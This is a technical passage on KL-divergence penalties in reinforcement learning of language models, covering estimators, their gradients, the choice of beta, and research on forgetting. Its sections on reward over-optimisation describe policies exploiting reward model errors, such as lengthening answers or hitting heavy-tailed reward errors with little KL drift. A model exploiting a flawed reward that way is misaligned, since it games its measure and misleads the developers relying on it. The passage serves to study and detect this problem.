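Suppose the parameters $\theta^*$ reproduce $\pi^*$ exactly. After a small step $\Delta$ away from them, the KL divergence from $\pi^*$ is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, so

$$J_\beta(\theta^*+\Delta) \approx \beta\ln Z - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\Delta$$

and the Hessian at the optimum is $-\beta F$. The reward determines where the optimum is but adds no curvature of its own there. At the optimum, the penalised reward $R - \beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $\beta\ln Z$ for every response, so all the advantages are zero. In the example, if the second logit is the only parameter, then $F = 0.65\times0.35 = 0.23$ and the second derivative of the objective is −0.11.

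The negative inverse of this Hessian is $\tfrac1\beta F^{-1}$, so a natural gradient step of size $1/\beta$ is a Newton step when the policy is close to the optimum.

If each response has its own logit, the same step reaches the optimum at once from any policy that gives every response some probability. The natural gradient then adds a multiple of each response's penalised reward to its logit. For a step size $\eta$,

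$$\ln\pi_{\text{new}} = \ln\pi + \eta\Big(R - \beta\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big) + \text{constant} = (1-\eta\beta)\ln\pi + \eta\beta\ln\pi^* + \text{constant}$$

With $\eta = 1/\beta$, the old policy disappears from the formula. In the example, this step size is 2, so the update adds 2 to the second logit and produces (0.31, 0.65, 0.04). An ordinary gradient step with a learning rate of 2 raises the second response's probability only to 0.31. With a natural gradient step size of 1, each update halves the remaining distance in the logits, and the second response's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.40, then 0.53, then 0.59.

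### What changes in a real network

The one-step result requires exact rewards for every response. The step moves the example policy 0.42 nats from the reference model, over 40 times TRPO's limit. With only a sample of responses, a step this large would also amplify the sampling noise.

The network may also be unable to represent $\pi^*$. If one parameter raises the second and third logits together, the best reachable policy in the example is (0.38, 0.41, 0.21). It is 0.21 nats from $\pi^*$ and gives the third response twice its reference probability, even though that response has zero reward. At such a policy, the penalised rewards generally still differ between responses, which adds a term to the Hessian beyond $-\beta F$.

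Even if the network can represent $\pi^*$, its logits are not linear in its weights, so the Newton interpretation holds only near the optimum. Damping slows progress even there. If $F$ has an eigenvalue $\lambda$ and the damping is $c$, a step of size $1/\beta$ leaves a fraction $c/(\lambda+c)$ of the error along the corresponding eigenvector. For the smaller eigenvalue of Sohl-Dickstein's matrix, 0.0013, and damping of 0.1, halving that error takes about 52 updates.

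The convergence theorems cover policies much simpler than a language model. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) studies multi-step decision problems in which every action in every state has its own logit. The objective rewards entropy, which is equivalent to penalising KL divergence from the uniform distribution. With exact gradients, each update shrinks the error by at least a constant factor, which equals the discount factor at the largest step size allowed. Close to the optimum, convergence becomes quadratic.

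*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyses policies whose logits are linear in fixed features, with a penalty for distance from a reference policy. After $t$ updates, the objective is within a multiple of $e^{-(t-1)}/\beta$ of its best value. Each update multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a fixed matrix of features. This resembles the natural gradient, but the Fisher matrix would also weight responses by their current probabilities. The constants omitted from this bound must depend on the learning rate, since a learning rate near zero would hardly change the policy. The proof also requires the feature vectors of all possible responses to the prompts in the data to be linearly independent. Nika and colleagues consider this a mild condition, but a language model has far more possible responses than parameters.

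### Three estimators of the penalty

Training code has to estimate $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from responses drawn from the policy. Let $\ell = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ be the log-ratio of a sampled output. Most software uses one of three estimators that John Schulman described in a blog post:

$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$$

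The average of $k_1$ is the KL divergence by definition. The average of $k_3$ is also the KL divergence, because $e^{-\ell}$ is the reference probability divided by the policy's probability and averages to 1 under the policy. This holds only if the policy can produce everything that the reference model can. $k_2$ is biased, but the bias is small if the policy has not moved far from the reference model.

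For example, raising the second logit of the reference model by 0.354 gives a policy of (0.645, 0.263, 0.092), which is 0.0114 nats from the reference model.

| Estimator | Average | Standard deviation of one sample |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.0114 | 0.156 |
| $k_2$ | 0.0122 | 0.015 |
| $k_3$ | 0.0114 | 0.013 |

$k_1$ requires about 134 times as many samples as $k_3$ for the same accuracy, because it is negative for two of the three responses and these values mostly cancel the positive ones. $k_3$ can lose this advantage when the policy is far from the reference model. For example, if an output is a thousand times less likely under the policy than under the reference model, its $k_3$ is 992.

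The average of $k_2$ is also an estimate of the Fisher quadratic form. If the policy's parameters are $\theta_{\text{ref}} + \Delta$, the log-ratio is $\Delta^\top s$ to first order, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12\ell^2\big] \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[ss^\top]\,\Delta = \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\Delta$$

In the example, $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ is 0.0121 when $F$ is the Fisher value of the new policy, and the average of $k_2$ is 0.0122. A developer can therefore estimate this quadratic form for a finished step from stored log-probabilities alone.

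### The gradient of each estimator

An accurate estimate of the KL divergence does not necessarily have the right gradient. Parameters affect the average of an estimator $k$ both through its value on each output and through the probability of drawing that output:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,s]$$

Code that adds $k$ to the loss and differentiates it computes only the first term, while code that subtracts $k$ from the reward as a fixed number computes only the second, through the policy gradient. The correct gradient of the penalty is $\mathbb{E}[\ell s]$.

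The gradient of $k_1$ is $s$, which averages to zero, so putting $k_1$ in the loss adds noise but no penalty. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward gives the correct penalty gradient, $\mathbb{E}[\ell s]$. The gradient of $k_2$ is $\ell s$, so $k_2$ gives the correct gradient when used in the loss, even though it is the only estimator whose value is biased. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, report finding losses with such gradient errors in open-source projects and published pseudocode.

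The gradient of $k_3$ is $s - e^{-\ell}s$. Its average is $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]$, which is the gradient of the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, whereas the intended penalty is the reverse KL. (Tang and Munos call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ the "reverse" KL.) The next table lists the expected gradients and their values for the second logit in the same example.

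| Estimator | As a loss | Value | In the reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Zero | 0 | Reverse KL | 0.0686 |
| $k_2$ | Reverse KL | 0.0686 | Neither KL | 0.0065 |
| $k_3$ | Forward KL | 0.0626 | Reverse KL minus forward KL | 0.0059 |

$k_3$ in the reward gives almost no penalty for small moves, because the two KL gradients agree to first order and cancel. It can even push the model further from the reference, because $k_3$ is never negative and subtracting it from the reward also penalises outputs that are already less likely than under the reference model. If the second logit had fallen by 0.354 instead, the correct gradient would be −0.045, but $k_3$ in the reward would give +0.006 and lower the logit further.

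Using $k_3$ as a loss makes little difference while the policy stays close to the reference, because forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient there. But with a weak penalty, the two KLs lead to different policies. Tang and Munos give the optimum under a forward KL penalty as $\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - R(y))$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.1$, this policy gives the two unrewarded responses a combined probability of 7.8%, compared with 0.02% under reverse KL.

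They also argue that the penalty from a $k_3$ loss is an accident, because multiplying the term $e^{-\ell} - 1$ by any constant leaves the estimator's average unchanged but multiplies its average gradient by that constant.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) corrects $k_1$ and $k_3$ by multiplying them by a ratio whose value is always 1 but whose derivative is the score. This restores the missing term, so both the value and the gradient are unbiased. All of these results assume that the samples come from the current policy. Samples from an older rollout policy also need importance ratios.

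### The effect of a token on later text

GRPO adds a separate $k_3$ loss for each token, based on that token's log-ratio $\ell_t$. Tang and Munos show that such losses contain a second error, even if each token's gradient is correct. The gradient of the KL divergence between whole responses is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t s_t \sum_{u\ge t}\ell_u\Big]$$

but a token-by-token loss with the correct $k_2$ gradient gives only $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t s_t\ell_t\big]$. It leaves out the effect of each token on the contexts in which the model generates later tokens.

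Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability under both the policy and the reference model. The two models continue identically after A, but their continuations after B have a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, so the KL of the whole response is 0.25 nats. The token-by-token loss gives the first token a gradient of zero, because its own probabilities match the reference model's. The gradient of the whole-response KL with respect to B's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the penalty should make B less likely.

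With $k_3$, each token's loss has the gradient of a forward KL, but the preceding text comes from the policy, not the reference model. According to Tang and Munos, the sum of these token gradients is then not part of the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

They tested how much these errors matter with Llama models and the 7,500 training problems of MATH. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained for reward with $\beta = 0.001$, $k_3$ as a loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards for the same KL divergence, while $k_1$ as a loss gave the highest KL for a given reward. The errors mattered more when the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, because the KL was large from the start. The token-by-token $k_3$ loss reduced the reverse KL only a little, and the correct token-by-token gradient reduced it more. The full gradient did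 better still, especially with variance reduction.

However, the full gradient is noisier, because every token's score is multiplied by a sum over the rest of the response. Zhang and Ba argue that developers should use the token-by-token penalty for long reasoning, where rewards are reliable. On questions that require a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 10.6% with WARP, a method that penalises the KL of whole responses, and 31.2% with GRPO. But WARP is a separate training method, so the difference may have other causes.

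### Experiments on estimator and placement

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with five responses per prompt and $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. All responses came from the current policy. They did not test $k_2$.

| Estimator and position | Result |
|---|---|
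| $k_1$ in the loss | Unstable for some values of $\beta$ with Qwen, and for all except 0.1 with Llama |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Partial or complete collapse for every $\beta$ and both models |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the reward | Stable, with the best final accuracy |

The instability of $k_1$ in the loss probably comes from its noise, which grows in proportion to $\beta$. Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and variance cause the instability of $k_3$ in the reward. The wrong-way push in the three-response example may be part of that bias.

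They also tested the two stable methods on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology. With $\beta = 0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss by the following relative amounts.

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

The gradient from $k_3$ in the loss has two errors. It corresponds to the wrong direction of KL, and it omits the effect on later tokens. This comparison does not show which error matters more. The two methods may also apply penalties of different strength at the same $\beta$, and lower values of $\beta$ gave better results for both. Another run with Qwen supports the gradient explanation. It used $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, and it beat $k_3$ in the loss alone on every test.

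Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward can still fail if the code then normalises the rewards as GRPO does. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that training collapsed with this combination for all three Qwen3 models they trained. When every sampled response to a prompt is correct, the rewards differ only by $\beta\ell$, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels $\beta$. The penalty then becomes as strong as the reward for a correct answer on other prompts, however small $\beta$ is. Shah and colleagues avoided this by using methods that do not divide by the standard deviation.

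The FRPO method of Yao and colleagues normalises the task rewards, then subtracts $\beta\sum_{u\ge t}\ell_u$ from the advantage of token $t$. This keeps the effect of token $t$ on later tokens, takes about ten lines of code and needs no extra pass through the model.

### Choosing β

In the three-response example, $\beta$ has the following effect on the optimal policy.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the rewarded response | KL from the reference model | Small-step estimate of the KL |
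|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.109 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.61 | 8.0 |

The last column is $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. This formula comes from taking a natural gradient step of size $1/\beta$ from the reference model. For a small target KL of $K$ nats per response, a developer can therefore start with $\beta \approx \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$. The formula fails when $\beta$ is small, because the KL of the optimal policy levels off. With rewards of 0 and 1, that KL can't exceed $-\ln p$, or 1.61 nats here, where $p$ is the reference model's success rate. A policy in training can drift much further, since many changes to its wording don't affect the reward.

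Most of the experiments described here fix $\beta$ in advance, and several compare a few values. The alternative is to choose a target KL and let the code adjust $\beta$. In the GPT-2 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues computed the relative difference between measured and target KL after each batch, capped it at 20% in either direction, and changed $\beta$ by a tenth of that percentage, so $\beta$ could rise or fall by at most 2% per batch. This method adapts to the scale of the reward, but it lowers $\beta$ whenever the KL is below the target, even if moving further from the reference model would not increase the reward.

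### Moving the reference model

The strength of the penalty also depends on which model serves as the reference. Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference model with a moving average of the policy's parameters, which the code updates by $\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \rho\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\rho)\,\theta$. They recommend $\rho = 0.99$ with an update every 10 training steps, but their stability analysis assumes an update after every step. The gradient of the penalty near the reference model is about $\beta F\delta$, where $\delta = \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$. With a learning rate $\alpha$, one step multiplies the part of $\delta$ along an eigenvector of $F$ by $\rho - \alpha\beta\lambda$ and adds the contribution of the reward. Training is therefore stable if

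$$\alpha\beta\lambda_{\max} < 1+\rho$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$. For a fixed reference model, $\rho = 1$ and the limit is 2. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 0.001$, an ordinary gradient step would break this limit only if $\lambda_{\max}$ exceeded two billion. (Adam rescales the gradient, so the calculation does not carry over directly.)

A moving reference model slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If the reward keeps pushing in one direction, $\delta$ settles at a constant size while both models continue to move. With a fixed reference model, the growing penalty eventually balances the reward.

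In Zhang and Ba's search experiment, the moving reference raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. Replacing the sampled $k_3$ loss with a KL estimate computed mostly from the 32 most probable tokens at each position raised it to 42.3% with forward KL and 36.4% with reverse KL. Noise in the penalty may therefore matter at least as much as the choice of reference model on this task.

### Training without the penalty

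Many developers who train models to reason set $\beta$ to zero. A program that checks answers does not become less accurate when the policy's responses change, so one of the main reasons for the penalty no longer applies. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would use, and leaves the policy freer to explore.

In theory, a small penalty should hardly prevent a policy from learning correct answers. Moving all the probability to a response with reference probability $p$ incurs a penalty of $-\beta\ln p$, which is less than a reward of 1 if $p > e^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, this threshold is two in a billion. With $\beta = 1$, it is 37%, which rules out most of what the policy could learn from training.

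The experiments do not settle the question. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a penalty did best, but the penalised runs used a fairly high $\beta$ of 0.1. The penalty was useful when generation ran alongside training, with responses from policies 5 to 20 updates old. On Countdown, a task of combining numbers to reach a target, training was unstable without a penalty but stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, at a $\beta$ of only 0.005. A per-update trust region might have helped there too. Shah and colleagues also note that regularly resetting the reference model can close the gap between runs with and without a penalty.

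Yao and colleagues trained three models on about 12,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | No penalty | $k_3$ in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 36.2 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 55.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

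Training with the usual $k_3$ loss scored higher than training without a penalty on all six benchmarks for the 4-billion-parameter model, but lower on all six for the 30-billion-parameter model. Model size may not explain the difference. With the $k_3$ loss, the smaller model solved 51% of the 2025 AIME problems and the larger one only 22%, which suggests that individual runs varied a great deal. FRPO scored higher on average than training without a penalty for all three models, so some of the apparent harm from KL penalties may come from how the code implements them.

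Zhang and Ba report that they needed a small positive $\beta$ to prevent collapse when training all of a model's parameters, but their main results do not include a run without it. When rewards are checkable, a developer can reasonably try a $\beta$ of zero alongside a small positive value if the responses are fresh, and keep the penalty if they come from much older policies. The case for removing the penalty is much weaker with a learned reward model, which can become inaccurate as the policy drifts.

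## Reading total KL during training: reward over-optimisation and forgetting

Training code can measure total drift, the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial model, even when training uses no KL penalty. Developers use it to judge whether the policy has begun to exploit errors in the reward model and how much of its earlier ability it may have lost.

### How small updates add up

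Suppose a run consists of updates $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$. As long as the Fisher matrix stays roughly constant, the quadratic approximation gives a total drift of

$$\tfrac12\Big(\sum_i\Delta_i\Big)^\top F\Big(\sum_i\Delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \tfrac12\Delta_i^\top F\Delta_i + \sum_{i<j}\Delta_i^\top F\Delta_j$$

The first sum on the right adds up the KL divergences of the single updates. For 400 updates of 0.00001 nats each, it is 0.004 nats. The second sum depends on how closely the updates align in direction. If their directions are unrelated, it is close to zero and the total stays near 0.004 nats. If all the updates are identical, the combined step is 400 times as long as one update, so its KL divergence is 160,000 times as large, or 1.6 nats. Even an average cosine of 0.01 between pairs of updates, with angles measured using $F$, raises the total to 0.02 nats.

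The ratio of the total drift to the sum of the single-update KLs is near 1 if the policy is wandering, and near the number of updates if it is moving steadily in one direction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that total drift in PPO runs without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so successive updates must have pointed in largely the same direction.

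### Reward against the square root of KL

For a small step, KL grows with the square of the step's length and the gain in reward is proportional to the length, so a plot of reward against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ starts as a straight line.

If rewards are normally distributed under the reference model, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the line stays straight at any KL. The optimal policy for a penalty weight $\beta$ raises the mean reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a KL of $K = \sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A gain of two standard deviations therefore requires 2 nats, and a gain of four requires 8.

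Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants at Anthropic and found that the reward model's score rose approximately linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. But they also found that their reward models became less calibrated and less robust at high scores, and that crowdworkers' ratings of the policies did not match the reward models' predictions.

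### Reward over-optimisation

Measuring this mismatch precisely would take a very large number of human labels. Gao and colleagues therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used 90,000 of them to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty and best-of-$n$ sampling, and tracked the gold reward. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

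In both cases, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of total drift, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and $\beta$ here is not a penalty weight. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 6 nats, then confirmed it up to 10 nats, at $n = 60{,}000$. The PPO formula cannot hold near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at zero KL.

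Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for PPO. The shape of each curve around its peak does not depend on the constants.

| KL as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Share of the peak gain, PPO | Share of the peak gain, best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 85% | 75% |
| 1/2 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
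| 4 | 61% | 0% |

If these formulas hold, stopping PPO at half the ideal KL loses only 5% of the gain, so a developer who is unsure of the ideal KL should favour stopping early.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so their peaks came later and were higher. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at nearly the same KL. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gain. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so its effect resembled early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters.

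Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the decline. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent normal noise with a third of the gold reward's variance, then the gold reward rises by 75% of every gain in the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the comparison data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and the policy then lengthens its answers well beyond the point where this is true.

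New comparisons of the current policy's responses can correct such errors. Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with equal amounts of comparison data, and crowdworkers preferred the one whose data included responses from earlier RLHF policies. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing a run into $k$ stages, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d\ln k$ to the final gold reward if the constants stay the same and the stages' distances add up to $d$.

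### Later evidence on over-optimisation

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the PPO formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. They used GPT-4 to judge quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ did about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the decline in quality remains uncertain. The decline still occurs with recent methods, as in the DPPO runs with a learned reward.

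*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the number of comparisons, $M$. For normally distributed rewards, it proves that the true gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise this limit. Raising $pM$ from 1,000 to 100,000 moves that point from 7.6 to 12.2 nats and increases the largest possible gain by only 27%.

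The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted equally well. This is good evidence that more data helps slowly, but it doesn't give a KL limit for a training run, because the experiments selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy. The bound also doesn't explain why gold reward falls. A policy that maximises the best possible estimate of the reward, given the comparisons, never loses expected reward by moving further.

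Total KL can also be large without over-optimisation. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, omits the KL penalty because a policy can move far from its starting point as it learns long chains of reasoning.

A single dip or overshoot is weak evidence of a problem. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared runs with different penalty weights and found that final reward did not change steadily with KL, probably because of training noise. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the KL of ordinary RLHF runs rose too far and then fell as training converged. A rule that stops training at a fixed KL could have ended such a run too early.

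### RL's Razor: KL and forgetting

Even if the reward is accurate, a policy can lose abilities that the reward does not measure. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They tried dozens of hyperparameter settings and tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. The GRPO models learned the new tasks with almost no loss on the benchmarks, while the supervised models lost much more for the same gain. A 7-billion-parameter robot model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference.

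The best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, measured on prompts from the new task, where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the fine-tuned one. A developer can therefore measure it without data from the old tasks. A quadratic function of this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

For a more controlled test, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that classifies images of digits as odd or even, where an answer is correct if it is any digit of the right parity. They measured forgetting on images of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify.

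| Predictor of forgetting in the small network | R² |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ on the new task | 0.96 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in parameters, weighted by the Fisher matrix of the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in parameters, unweighted | 0.34 |

The second row is the direction that RLHF code usually records, and it does nearly as well. Fisher-weighted distance does surprisingly poorly, given that half its square should approximate the KL on the old task for small steps. Perhaps the steps were too large for the quadratic approximation, or the calculation used only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix.

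Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting because it trains on the policy's own responses. Training only on the policy's correct responses, without penalising wrong ones, preserved old abilities as well as GRPO did. SimPO, which learns from fixed examples of good and bad responses, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. In the small network, supervised training on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

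### Why a policy's own samples favour a small KL

Suppose a model gives three responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second and third are both correct. Conditioning the model on being correct gives (0, 0.67, 0.33), which is the closest always-correct policy to the original in $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, at 1.20 nats. Sampling from the model and discarding wrong responses produces exactly this distribution. A supervised dataset might contain only the third response, and a model that fits it perfectly is 2.30 nats from the original.

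Shenfeld and colleagues argue that policy gradient training repeatedly moves the policy towards its own correct responses, and they prove that it converges to the closest perfect policy under certain conditions. The proof requires each update to fit the reweighted distribution almost exactly, but an ordinary gradient step moves only part of the way and favours common responses. If each response in the example has its own logit, exact gradient ascent in small steps raises the ratio of the two correct responses from 2:1 to 14:1 by the time accuracy reaches 99%. The KL at that point is 1.35 nats, while the minimum for that accuracy is 1.14. The natural gradient adds the same amount to both logits, so it keeps the ratio at 2:1 and reaches the minimum. Ordinary policy gradients therefore tend to find a nearby solution, but not necessarily the nearest one.

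The theorem also concerns $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, whereas the best predictor in the experiments was the opposite direction.

### Retaining by Doing

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference in forgetting with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B learned the number game Countdown from a larger model's answers, its accuracy rose by 25.5 points, but its average on other tasks fell by 36.4 points. GRPO raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

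Their explanation concerns how the two methods move probability. Supervised fine-tuning spreads the policy over everything in the data, while reinforcement learning can concentrate on part of the target. In a simulation where the policy is a single normal distribution, reinforcement learning forgets more, as this difference would suggest. But if the policy has one component for old knowledge and another for the new task, reinforcement learning moves the new component and leaves the old one almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning takes probability away from the old one. Chen and colleagues consider the two-component policy more like a language model. In the simulation, reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new target was far away.

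Both papers identify training on samples the policy itself recently generated as the main protection against forgetting, but they differ on how well KL predicts forgetting. Across all the models, tasks and methods that Chen and colleagues tested, the correlation between $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ and forgetting was only 0.52. Some of their results are below, where "self-training" means supervised fine-tuning on the initial model's own correct responses.

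| Model and new task | Method | KL from the initial model | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | Supervised | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | Self-training | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | Supervised | 9.2 | 11.9 |
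| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | Self-training | 3.0 | 14.0 |

On general knowledge, KL correctly separates GRPO from supervised fine-tuning for Llama, but it ranks the two supervised methods in the wrong order for both models. KL is even less reliable for comparing tasks, since one run with a KL of 70.6 showed no forgetting while another with a KL of 3.0 lost 14 points. Some of this mismatch may come from differences in response length or from noise, as each estimate used only 100 examples. A developer can therefore use KL to compare similar runs on one task, but should not reuse a threshold from another task or model.

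The self-training results are a problem for the theory in *RL's Razor*. The initial model's correct responses are samples from the closest perfect policy, yet training on them caused severe forgetting. Generating new samples at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting. The model probably memorises the few responses it sees and moves well past the distribution they came from. The KL readings for Llama-3.2-1B are consistent with this explanation, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

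### What a KL reading cannot show

Policies at the same KL can differ in almost every way that matters. In this example, only the second response earns a reward.

| Probabilities | KL from the reference model (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the reference model | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| (0.452, 0.484, 0.064) | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
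| (0.474, 0.200, 0.326) | 0.20 | 1.04 | 0.20 |

Entropy, the average of $-\ln\pi$ over the policy's own responses, measures how varied those responses are. Subtracting the entropy from the average of $-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the same responses gives the total KL. Recording both terms shows whether the policy's responses have become less varied or less likely under the reference model.

An average over prompts can hide large changes. A KL of 0.5 nats can mean that the policy moved by 0.5 nats on every prompt, or that it moved by 50 nats on 1% of prompts and not at all on the rest. A single KL figure for the whole run also cannot show whether the policy has optimised one objective more than another. In an early experiment by Bai and colleagues, the policy's harmlessness scores were already at the upper end of the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the usual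 range. They concluded that the policy had probably optimised helpfulness too little.

The reward model's errors may also be so extreme that a policy can exploit them with almost no drift. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy that raises the probability of a reward above 10,000 to 0.001 increases the average reward by more than 10, at a KL of only 0.0105 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that KL would allow a gain of at most 0.14. The other 99.9% of responses are as good as before, so the true quality hardly changes if the extreme rewards are errors. About 60% of batches of 500 responses would contain no example of the exploit.

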